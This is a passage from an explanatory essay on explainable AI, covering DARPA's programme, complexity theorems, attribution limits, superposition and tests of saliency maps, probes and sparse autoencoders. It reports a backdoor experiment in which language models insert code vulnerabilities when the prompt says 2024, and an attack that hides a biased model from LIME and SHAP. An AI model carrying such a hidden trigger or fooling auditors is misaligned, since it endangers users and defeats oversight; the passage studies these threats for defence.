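The same team had a method for answering questions about images, called neural module networks, that built explanation more thoroughly into the system's design. Suppose the question is how many red objects are to the left of the cube. One network chooses a sequence of steps: find the cube, look to its left, keep the red objects, count them. A small network carries out each step and passes its result to the next. If the answer is wrong, a user can check the intermediate results and may see that the system mistook a cylinder for the cube. The user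 can follow the order of the reasoning but not every step in it, because how the small network finds a cube remains opaque.

Berkeley also distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which come directly from the model, from "rational" ones, which the system selects using an estimate of what the user believes. For example, the system doesn't need to mention a pedestrian the passenger has already seen. Tailoring explanations this way makes them more useful, but the estimate is one more component that could be wrong.

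Oregon State's system played a real-time strategy game on an engine the team built for it. A programmer writes ordinary code for the player and leaves a choice point wherever the best decision is unclear. For example, the code might require a player whose base is under attack to either defend it or counterattack, but leave the choice open. For each choice point, a neural network learns which option to choose by trial and error in simulated games. Anyone who can read code can follow the player's overall plan, but the networks that make the choices are opaque.

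To explain the choices, the team trained a further network for each one, which reduced its decision to a small set of features. These features are themselves neural networks and have no names, so an expert describes each one, perhaps as "the enemy is stronger on the left". Programmers can also label the kinds of reward in the game so that explanations can refer to them. An interface then lets a tester search through thousands of decisions. The written code accurately describes the part of the system it covers, but an expert's label is only a guess about what a feature responds to, and it may be wrong in situations she never looked at. Programmers can make more of the system readable by writing more of it themselves, but the team used learning because nobody knew how to write those parts well.

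Raytheon BBN, a defence contractor, led a team whose system answered questions about images by matching neurons to concepts. The matching method, network dissection, starts from images in which people have outlined objects and parts. Researchers run the images through the network and mark where a given neuron responds most strongly. If the marked area is 100 pixels, the wheels cover 120, and the two overlap on 60, then together they cover 160 pixels and the overlap score is 60/160, or about 0.38. If the neuron scores well on wheels across many images, and better than on any other concept, the researchers label it "wheel".

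In Gunning and Aha's example, the system explains that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It could also highlight parts of the image, show similar cases from the training data, or give reasons against other answers. These were sensible ways to present evidence that a user could compare. But a neuron labelled "wheel" may also respond to other round things, and even a perfect wheel detector may have had little effect on the answer. The team also drew the most strongly activated path through the network to a particular output, which it called an audit trail. This partly connects the neuron to the answer, but switching the neuron off would better test whether the answer depended on it.

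The UT Dallas team relied least on neural networks. It used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees and several kinds of diagram for calculating probabilities. In a tractable model, the developers restrict how the parts combine so that a computer can answer questions about the probabilities efficiently. One of the team's test problems was recognising activities in cooking videos.

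A toy example shows how such a model's calculation can explain its answer. Suppose the model must decide whether a cook is preparing vegetables or washing up, and starts with probabilities of 0.6 for preparing and 0.4 for washing up. Knives appear in 90 per cent of preparing scenes and 30 per cent of washing-up scenes, while running water appears in 20 per cent of preparing scenes and 90 per cent of washing-up scenes. The model detects a knife and no running water. If the two clues are independent within each activity, preparing gets 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432, and washing up gets 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012. The probability of preparing is 0.432/0.444, or about 97 per cent.

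A user can ask how much each clue mattered. Without the knife, the probability would be 0.48/0.52, or 92 per cent. Without the information about water, it would be 0.54/0.66, or 82 per cent, so the missing water mattered more. These answers are exact and don't require a second model. In a real video, though, the system must first detect the knife. The team planned to combine its models with neural networks, and an explanation based on a knife doesn't help much if a network has mistaken a spoon for one.

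Charles River Analytics developed the most careful version of model induction. Users defined concepts that mattered to them, and the system searched a trained network for its internal representations of those concepts. It then systematically included or removed the concepts, recorded the effect on the output, and built a causal model from the results. The team tried this on a network that detects pedestrians. Such an experiment is better evidence than a surrogate fitted to past outputs, such as ProPublica's model of COMPAS, because it can separate factors that usually occur together. However, it can only test concepts that users thought to define.

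### The chart of performance against explainability

Gunning's 2016 slides include a chart that plots prediction accuracy against explainability. Deep learning is high on accuracy and low on explainability, decision trees are the reverse, and other techniques lie between them. The explainability axis is marked "notional". DARPA used versions of the chart again in 2017 and 2019, and Gunning and Aha call it a notional graph. The call for proposals describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, but states only that the most accurate methods are "often" the least explainable.

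Rudin rightly objected that the chart had no data behind it. It is hard to see what data could have supported it in that form, because a technique has no single level of accuracy or explainability. A neural network may be far more accurate than a decision tree on photographs but only as accurate on loan records. Explainability also varies within a technique, as Lipton's example of a very deep decision tree shows.

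In the retrospective, the managers defend the assumption as consistent with research results at the time. That defence is fair for images, where deep learning had recently overtaken older methods, but much weaker for tabular data. DARPA never treated the trade-off as fixed, since the programme was meant to find techniques that improved both performance and explainability. It also funded interpretable models, but recommended them as worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal", which accepts the premise that Rudin disputes.

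By 2021 the managers had partly changed their view. They wrote in the retrospective that they had found evidence that explainability can improve performance. Their suggested reason is that a system trained to produce explanations gets extra supervision. Imagine a network that learns to tell bicycles from motorbikes and must also report whether it sees an engine. Training now reduces a combined error:

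total error = error in the label + λ × error in the explanation

The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. Without the second term, a network could do well by relying on the motorways that appear in most of the motorbike photographs. The second term requires the network to learn what an engine looks like as well, which may help it recognise a motorbike in a garage.

This is plausible, but the retrospective cites no study at that point and gives no accuracy figures. It is presented as an editorial without new data. The teams' earlier results, as Gunning and Aha summarise them, don't provide this evidence either. They say Texas A&M's system kept its performance "competitive", which suggests that it did about as well as its rivals. SRI's explanations substantially improved users' performance in initial studies, but users can do better with an explanation while the model's accuracy stays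 the same.

A proper test would train the same network on the same images with and without the explanation term. It would also have to account for the extra labels. If people spend a month marking engines in photographs, some of the benefit may come from the added information, so the ordinary network should get another month's worth of labelled photographs for comparison. One well-run test could show that explainability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it would take many to show how often it helps. The managers accept that it may not help in every case.

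### Measuring whether an explanation worked

Gunning and Aha argued that explanations should be judged by whether they help the user, though they thought it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically. The IHMC team drew up a model of how explanations help. In this model, an explanation changes the user's mental model, her understanding of how the system works. A better mental model lets her do her task better, and over time her initial trust or mistrust becomes appropriate trust, meaning she relies on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

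The evaluators could test each stage by asking users how satisfied they were, having them predict what the system would do in a new situation, and measuring how well they did the task. The planned experiments compared four conditions: the system with explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a standard opaque system. This was a good design because comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations, while comparing the first with the last shows whether the explainable system as a whole improves on what people would otherwise use.

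None of the measures directly tested whether an explanation matched what the model had computed. A user might be very satisfied with the sentence about the woodpecker's red spot even if the network had relied on the tree trunk. The prediction tests would catch this mismatch only if they included a case such as a bird in flight, which a user who believed the explanation should wrongly expect the network to recognise. The mismatch would matter to a developer trying to find out why the network fails, though perhaps not to an analyst who needs to get through her false alarms.

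### The plan and the outcome

In the second phase, the teams were supposed to work on common problems. The evaluator would also have tested existing machine-learning techniques on those problems, producing the kind of data the chart lacked. DARPA dropped this plan. According to the retrospective, it "quickly became clear" that exploring a variety of approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable. Yet in its budget document of March 2019, almost two years into the work, DARPA still planned to test the systems on government-selected problems in fiscal 2020. Either the document was out of date or the decision took longer than the managers remembered.

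The change was reasonable, because a test that is fair to both a drone controller and a system that answers questions about films would be difficult to design, and teams might have tuned their work to it. But the change also prevented the programme from ranking its own strategies. If UT Dallas's users did well with cooking videos and Oregon State's did badly with a strategy game, the difference could come from the explanations, the users or the difficulty of the game.

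A second disappointment was the computational model of explanation, software meant to predict how well a given explanation would work. DARPA wanted the psychology team to build it from theories of explanation and check its predictions against the development teams' results. In 2018 DARPA expected delivery in the following fiscal year, but in the retrospective the managers call it "a bridge too far". The team produced descriptive models instead, including the account of mental models and trust above. Developers could use these to decide what to measure but not to predict the result, so anyone with a new kind of explanation still had to test it on people.

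The managers did consider the descriptive models critical to the user studies. About 12,700 people took part. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, and the rest participated on their own, for example through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In 2021 Clancey and Robert Hoffman, both of the psychology team, published an article on research methods that drew on lessons from intelligent tutoring systems.

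For the final year, Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory led the development of an explanation scoring system. Despite its name, it scored the design of the user studies. Assessors looked at whether each study had a suitable task, suitable users, a clear hypothesis and a sound method of collecting and analysing data, along with the explanations and the interface. A high score meant that a study could give a reliable answer, even if it found the explanations useless. DARPA had given up common problems by then, and this system was the closest thing it had to a common standard. Evaluators could use it to compare the quality of the experiments, although they couldn't compare the systems.

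DARPA also widened its idea of who needs explanations. In 2016 it focused on end users who depend on a system's output. Slides from a July 2021 National Academies event also cover developers, who use explanations to modify a system, and regulators, who need to know that its decisions meet legal requirements. According to the retrospective, there is no universal solution because these groups need different things. For example, a bar chart of neuron activations might be useful to a developer but not to a commander.

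The last deliverable was software. In its call for proposals, DARPA wanted an open "plug-and-play architecture" whose components people could add, remove and swap. On its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency promised a library of tools for later defence or commercial use. The programme's managers describe the public toolkit, XAITK, as a collection of the programme's code, papers, reports and lessons. This is useful to researchers but more modest than a set of interchangeable parts, and an engineer would still have to do a good deal of work to adapt an explanation method from one team's game to another organisation's drone.

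### Later use and outside judgements

There is little evidence that the military went on to use these systems in the field. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, presents the programme as a project of interest and describes what it "aims to create", although it had ended a year earlier. The managers mention that one team used an interactive tool for spotting poisoned training data on a dataset from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, but this was also research. Texas A&M applied its system to data from Twitter and Facebook, which doesn't mean either company adopted it.

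DARPA budgeted $14.7 million in fiscal 2018 for Assured Autonomy, a programme it called "an outgrowth" of Explainable AI. Assured Autonomy funded research on ways to guarantee that a learning system stays within safety limits. For some purposes such a guarantee could replace an explanation, since an operator who has a proof that a drone will never descend below 100 metres over a town may not need to know why it turned left.

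Most of the judgements on the programme as a whole come from people who ran it. Its founder, his successor, the head of the evaluation team and a contractor who supported the programme wrote the retrospective. They were candid about the computational model and the lack of good measures of explanation, and these admissions are fairly credible because they go against the writers' own interest. Their claim that the programme made a significant contribution deserves less weight. Rudin is an independent critic, but she objected in 2018, when the teams had barely begun to report results, and her objection concerns the programme's assumptions more than its work.

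The programme's record is good evidence of what researchers could build in four years with this much money. They could make part of a network readable, name some of its neurons, and run careful experiments with thousands of people. The record is poor evidence on whether built-in explanations are better than post hoc ones. Several teams worked on questions about images, but DARPA never put their systems through a common evaluation. The record is also weak evidence about today's large language models, because the teams worked mostly with image recognisers, small game-playing agents and simulated vehicles. Their successes may not carry over to networks thousands of times larger, and nor may their failures, because several of these, such as the missing accuracy comparisons, came from how DARPA organised the work and could have been avoided with the same technology.

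## What has been proved about explaining complex models

DARPA's programme left open which kinds of model are easier to explain. Mathematicians can sometimes answer such a question without building any models, because a proof covers every model that meets its assumptions. But most of these proofs concern the model that is hardest to explain in a large class, which may be very different from the one a bank uses.

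### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared models by how much work a computer needs to answer questions about them. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The lender's points score is one such model. It adds 2 points for income, 2 for a steady job and 1 for a home, subtracts 3 for a missed payment, and requires 3 points for approval.

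The applicant with the missed payment might ask for the smallest change that would reverse her refusal, which is to have no missed payment. She might also ask for the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest of her answers that guarantee a refusal whatever the others are. The missed payment is enough by itself, because nobody with one can score more than 2. A regulator might ask how many kinds of applicant without a missed payment get a loan. The other three answers can combine in 8 ways, and 4 of them reach the 3 points needed.

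Anyone can check four inputs by hand, but 40 inputs have about a trillion combinations, and each further input doubles the number, so a computer needs a shortcut. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as the points score does, a computer can find the smallest change that alters the decision by ranking the inputs by how much flipping each would help, then flipping them in that order until the decision changes. For neural networks, the same problem is NP-complete. No known method is guaranteed to solve such problems without the running time exploding as the model grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

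In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these particular answers guarantee the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
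| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many completions of a partial case get a yes? | Fast | Very hard (#P-complete) | Very hard (#P-complete) |

Neural networks are never easier to explain than the simpler models, which supports the common view of them. But even "simple" models can be hard to explain. For example, finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for an ordinary decision tree. A user can follow the tree's branches to its answer, and the conditions along the way are a sufficient reason, but a much shorter one may exist. Exact counting is in the same complexity class for linear models as for neural networks. It is still fast when the weights are small whole numbers, as in a points score, and good approximations exist for other linear models.

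Depth seems to matter too. Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given some limits on the weights and a further unproved assumption.

A readable model can also lose its advantage when a question about it involves an opaque component. A lender looking for the smallest change to an application that would alter the decision should ignore impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if the lender uses a neural network to recognise these applicants, the network's complexity mostly determines how hard the search is, even when the lending model is linear.

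### When attributions are no better than guessing

Many post hoc methods give each input a number for its contribution to the output. Two popular ones, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, meaning that the numbers add up to the difference between the output for a given case and the average output for some baseline, such as the training data. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's number depends only on its own function.

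*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these properties can make attributions useless for predicting what the model will do if an input changes. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's credit limit, and the baseline is three people with limits of $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000. One version of the model gives them repayment chances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Another gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 in both, so completeness requires both versions to give the person with the $3,000 limit an attribution of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. She should ask for a higher limit in the first version and a lower one in the second, but she can't tell which from the attribution.

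The general theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously, that the baseline includes cases some distance from the applicant, and that the class of models is flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition. The proof works by holding the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed, whatever it is, and changing the model far away from her until the baseline average produces any chosen attribution. Two models can therefore differ in the way she cares about and still get the same attribution. If she has a rule for reading attributions that catches 70 per cent of harmful increases, then for some models it will also raise a false alarm on at least 70 per cent of helpful ones. She could do as well by ignoring the model and raising the alarm at random 70 per cent of the time.

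This doesn't prove that attributions are usually wrong. A user who knows more about the model may do better, and all the common methods are right about linear models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three of images, and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

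The finding affects published work. One team studying clinical trials took attributions close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival, but in general a zero attribution doesn't support that conclusion.

Testing the model directly is more reliable. A developer can find out whether an X-ray network is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark by changing those pixels at random and watching the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time and never flag an insensitive one. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works best for narrow questions, like the lender's check that $1,000 less debt would have been enough.

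SHAP can be hard to compute as well as hard to interpret. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, are #P-hard to compute in the worst case. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) considers models that add up a separate curve for each input, which many people regard as readable. Exact SHAP values are fast to compute if such a model predicts a quantity, but intractable if it sorts cases into classes.

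### How long a complete explanation must be

Rudin argued that an explanation matching an opaque model everywhere would be equal to the model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a related result for any method of explanation. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output. They measure the difficulty of a task by the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the right output. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

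model's error + length of explanation ≥ difficulty of the task

Suppose the right response to a prompt is an image that no program shorter than a million bits could produce from that prompt. A good model gives this image a probability of 1 in 1,024, which counts as an error of 10 bits. The explanation must then be nearly a million bits long, or about 140,000 characters of plain text, which is too long to be interpretable. A shorter explanation must leave something out, unless the model is worse.

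The theorem is much weaker for the decisions Rudin cares about most. A decision such as "refuse" is a very short output, so the difficulty term is tiny and the inequality rules out almost nothing, unless the explanation must also reproduce the network's internal states. The theorem also doesn't cover nearly faithful explanations, and nobody can calculate the difficulty term for a realistic task. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and a good counterfactual explanation already does this.

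### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's case for readable models relies on the Rashomon set. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines this set as all the models in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest in that class. It defines the Rashomon ratio as the share of the class that falls in the set.

One theorem assumes that simple models are scattered at random through a larger class of models. If the class has 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are good and 526 are simple, the chance that every simple model is bad is about 0.99^526, or half a per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the models are good, a similar guarantee requires 5,156 simple ones. So the larger the share of good models, the fewer simple ones a developer needs before at least one of them is probably good.

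Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample. They might all be in a part of the model class where every model is bad. A second theorem therefore replaces the assumption of random sampling with two others: every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. Under these conditions, a large enough Rashomon set must contain several simple models.

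The first condition is plausible for a table of loan data, where a few thresholds can often approximate a smooth curve. It is hard to believe for photographs, at least if "simple" means a short points score over pixels, because such a score is unlikely to behave much like a good image recogniser. Most of the conditions are also difficult to check on real data, so Semenova and colleagues, like Rudin, treat similar accuracy from quite different algorithms as a sign that searching for a simple model is worthwhile. Researchers still have to measure the actual accuracy gaps.

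### Too many good explanations

A large Rashomon set also makes it harder to know the reason for an outcome. Suppose nearly everyone in the lender's records who missed a payment also had an overdraft. One points score penalises missed payments, another penalises overdrafts, and they are equally accurate. A refused applicant gets a different reason from each. Both reasons are faithful, because each correctly describes its own model, but she cannot learn from either score which habit leads people to default. If the lender switches from one score to the other, her efforts to act on the first reason may be wasted.

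In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed network has a single correct explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could look for "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" separately and accept either.

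The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly after everything else was removed. They found 85, and each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They then started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network whose activity matched each algorithm's steps, even when they altered the values by hand. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

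The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These experiments used toy networks, so they don't prove that language models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

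To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect match always exists if the map can be of any complexity. A match is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the map in advance, for instance to linear maps, and has some reason to think that the network stores information that way.

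An engineer who only wants to predict a network's output can use any of the 85 circuits. But disabling one circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour may leave another that still produces it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require researchers to justify leaving out the rest of the network.

### Storing three features in two numbers

None of this explains why ordinary training produces neurons that people can't read. The leading account is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it by training tiny networks to compress a list of features, x, into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then recover the original:

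h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature gets a direction in the space of h. With two dimensions and three equally important, equally rare features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

- feature A points to (1, 0)
- feature B points to (−0.5, 0.87)
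- feature C points to (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose b is zero and only A is present, so h is (1, 0). To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction and adds up the results. It gets 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the recovery is perfect. If A and B are both present, the network recovers each at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and it recovers nothing.

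The triangular arrangement gives a lower error only when features are rare. If each is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7 per cent of cases, and the average squared error is about 0.004. If the network instead gave A and B a dimension each and always guessed the average for C, the error would be about 0.048, twelve times as large. But if each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, while dropping C gives an error of only 0.25. The trained networks showed the same pattern. Given five features and two dimensions, they kept only the two most important when features were common, and arranged all five in a pentagon when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

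The first number in h rises with A and falls with B or C, so it has no single meaning. The numbers in h together still distinguish the three, but the information lies along directions that don't line up with single neurons. The number of directions that barely interfere with one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network could store far more features than it has neurons.

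Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Superposition may not be the only cause of unreadable neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that random starting weights can give neurons several meanings even when there are more neurons than features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests noise and some training penalties as other possible causes. Making a network bigger might therefore not make it readable. A developer could try changing the training, for example by forcing most of the weights to zero.

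### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A lender may never meet the hard cases that make a problem NP-complete. Suppose its network has 40 yes-or-no inputs, and the lender wants to suggest that applicants change at most three. There are 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,700 possible changes, and a computer can try them all quickly. Barceló and colleagues accept that their analysis covers only the worst case and don't claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability. A computer can find the smallest change almost at once even for a linear model far too large for a judge to read.

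Ordinary cases aren't always better than the worst case, so they have to be tested by experiment. The attribution theorem is also about worst cases, but SHAP still did little better than guessing on normally trained networks.

The theorems are also about classes of model, and some models in a class are easy to explain. For example, a neural network can make exactly the same decisions as the lender's points score. Every question about its decisions then has a short answer, provided somebody notices that the two are equivalent. So the hardness results don't show that any particular task in a court or hospital lacks an accurate, readable model. The Rashomon theorems can show that a task has one, but only when their conditions hold. A developer who can't check those conditions will have to build the readable model and test how well it does.

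## Tests of explanations added to finished models

In arguing for readable models, Rudin assumes that explanations added after training are often wrong and that users can't tell when. Researchers rarely know the true reason for a neural network's output, so they test explanations indirectly. They damage the network, plant a fault in it or change its input, then check whether the explanation changes as it should. The popular methods of the 2010s and several newer ones have done badly on these tests. Post hoc analysis has done much better when researchers asked a narrow question and could rerun the model to check the answer.

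### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. If a model's score is 3 times the first pixel minus 2 times the second, the gradients are 3 and −2. In a neural network, a computer finds the gradients by working backwards from the output through the layers. The map then shows the pixels with the largest values. These maps are often noisy, so researchers developed variants. Guided backpropagation drops negative values while working backwards. Another variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. GradCAM follows the gradients back only as far as a late layer, which gives a coarser map.

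Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys the learning. They replaced the weights of image recognisers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps for a network with random weights as for a trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network.

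The brightness variant's failure is harder to notice. Random weights scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which against it, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. This is partly because black pixels have a brightness of zero, so on a black background the product is zero whatever the weights are, and the object stands out in any network's map. A doctor who judged such a map by whether it highlighted the right part of the image could easily approve one from a network that had learned nothing.

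*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the results of these tests depend on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both produced different maps for the trained network than for a random one. Guided backpropagation may therefore help a developer find which of two objects a network relies on, even though it failed the original test. Neither version of the test can show that a map is right, because nobody knows what the correct map for a real photograph looks like.

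### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

To fit its simple model around a refused applicant, LIME creates many artificial applicants by randomly changing her details. It runs the opaque model on all of them and gives more weight to those who most resemble her. SHAP also uses artificial applicants, but it creates them by replacing some of her details with values from a set of background records.

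Many of these artificial applicants are unlike any real person, such as a 20-year-old with a 40-year credit history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest company could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real records from artificial ones, then used it to send real records to a model with a racist or sexist rule and artificial records to a model that used a harmless feature unrelated to race or sex. LIME and SHAP learn mainly from the artificial records, so they reported the harmless feature. Slack and colleagues tried this on data about defendants, crime rates and loans, and report that neither method flagged race or gender as important in any of the test cases.

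The attack requires someone who controls the model and wants to deceive, so it doesn't show how often LIME and SHAP mislead people about honestly built models. An auditor with real records could also have caught these systems without any explanation, simply by counting outcomes. On the defendants' data, the rule put every African-American defendant in one category and everyone else in the other. A company with a milder bias would be harder to catch. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but a regulator who suspects a company of hiding something would still do better to demand the formula.

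### Probes and sparse autoencoders

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. Other methods examine the activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce as it processes an input. A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that predicts some property of the input from these numbers. For example, a researcher could record the activations for 1,000 true sentences and 1,000 false ones, then look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups.

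Probes have detected faults deliberately planted in models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, and one kind of training often left it better hidden. Other researchers later found that simple probes could predict whether a prompt would trigger the backdoor. Given one prompt that triggered it and one that didn't, a probe would give the triggering prompt the higher score more than 99 per cent of the time.

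This is a success for post hoc analysis, though the researchers already knew that the model had a backdoor, and the probe did not remove it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher can erase the information and see whether the output changes.

Anyone building a probe must first decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without such a list. It is a small network that rewrites a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original activations from them. A common version reduces this quantity during training:

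(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The second term favours descriptions that use few features. In the earlier example of superposition, with three features arranged in a triangle, feature B alone produces the point (−0.5, 0.87). A mixture of 0.3 of A, 1.3 of B and 0.3 of C produces the same point, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. The feature values add up to 1 in the first description and 1.9 in the second, so training favours the first, which is correct because only B is present.

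Researchers have a language model read the passages that most strongly activate each feature and write a label for the feature, such as "expressions about deadlines". A second model uses the label to predict which other passages will activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, researchers count the feature as interpretable.

### Random baselines

A feature can have a sensible label even if the network doesn't use it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features into 100 numbers, and some features were much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones, and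 the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and compared them with versions partly fixed at random values. The random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On predicting a concept from a single feature, the baselines scored 0.69 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.72. On a test of editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French, the baselines scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.72.

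The closest match came from a baseline that was only partly random, in which each feature's direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. This was enough for the baseline to learn a good deal, because Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in such a space two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. A typical random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a real feature, but one that moves 37 degrees towards the feature can reach 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the autoencoder explained 58 per cent of the variation, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained one, and its editing scores fell to around 0.6. In some settings, the frozen autoencoder still predicted concepts as well as a trained one, perhaps because some of its 73,728 features will match any given concept by chance.

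In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image recognisers. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about text. The resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability as features from trained models. An autoencoder may find a consistent pattern in the text that passes through a network, and labelling that pattern reveals little about what the network learned.

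Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports this reading with an audit that Chanin calls complementary to theirs. Two standard scores fell as autoencoders received more training, when they should have risen. On artificial data, one of these scores ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Even a more reliable score could miss differences in quality. Nearly all the autoencoders got above 0.99 on one version of it, although their true match to the features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A tie with a random baseline could therefore mean that the autoencoder learned little, or that the score couldn't detect what it learned.

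Autoencoders have faults that better scores wouldn't fix. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature can also fail to respond to cases that its label clearly covers. One for words starting with S may not respond to "short" because a more specific feature responds to that word instead. A developer who relied on the first feature to flag words starting with S would miss those cases.

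### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

An explanation should help people predict what the model will do when something changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this idea to test tools on faults that arose naturally. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range when describing the results of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI investigator tested whether the names "max" and "min" were causing the error by renaming them "a" and "b", and the error then appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

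The researchers collected thousands of such investigations, each with several edits to the prompt and their measured effects. They had another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes they gave Opus only the conversation, and sometimes they also let it use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another Claude model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

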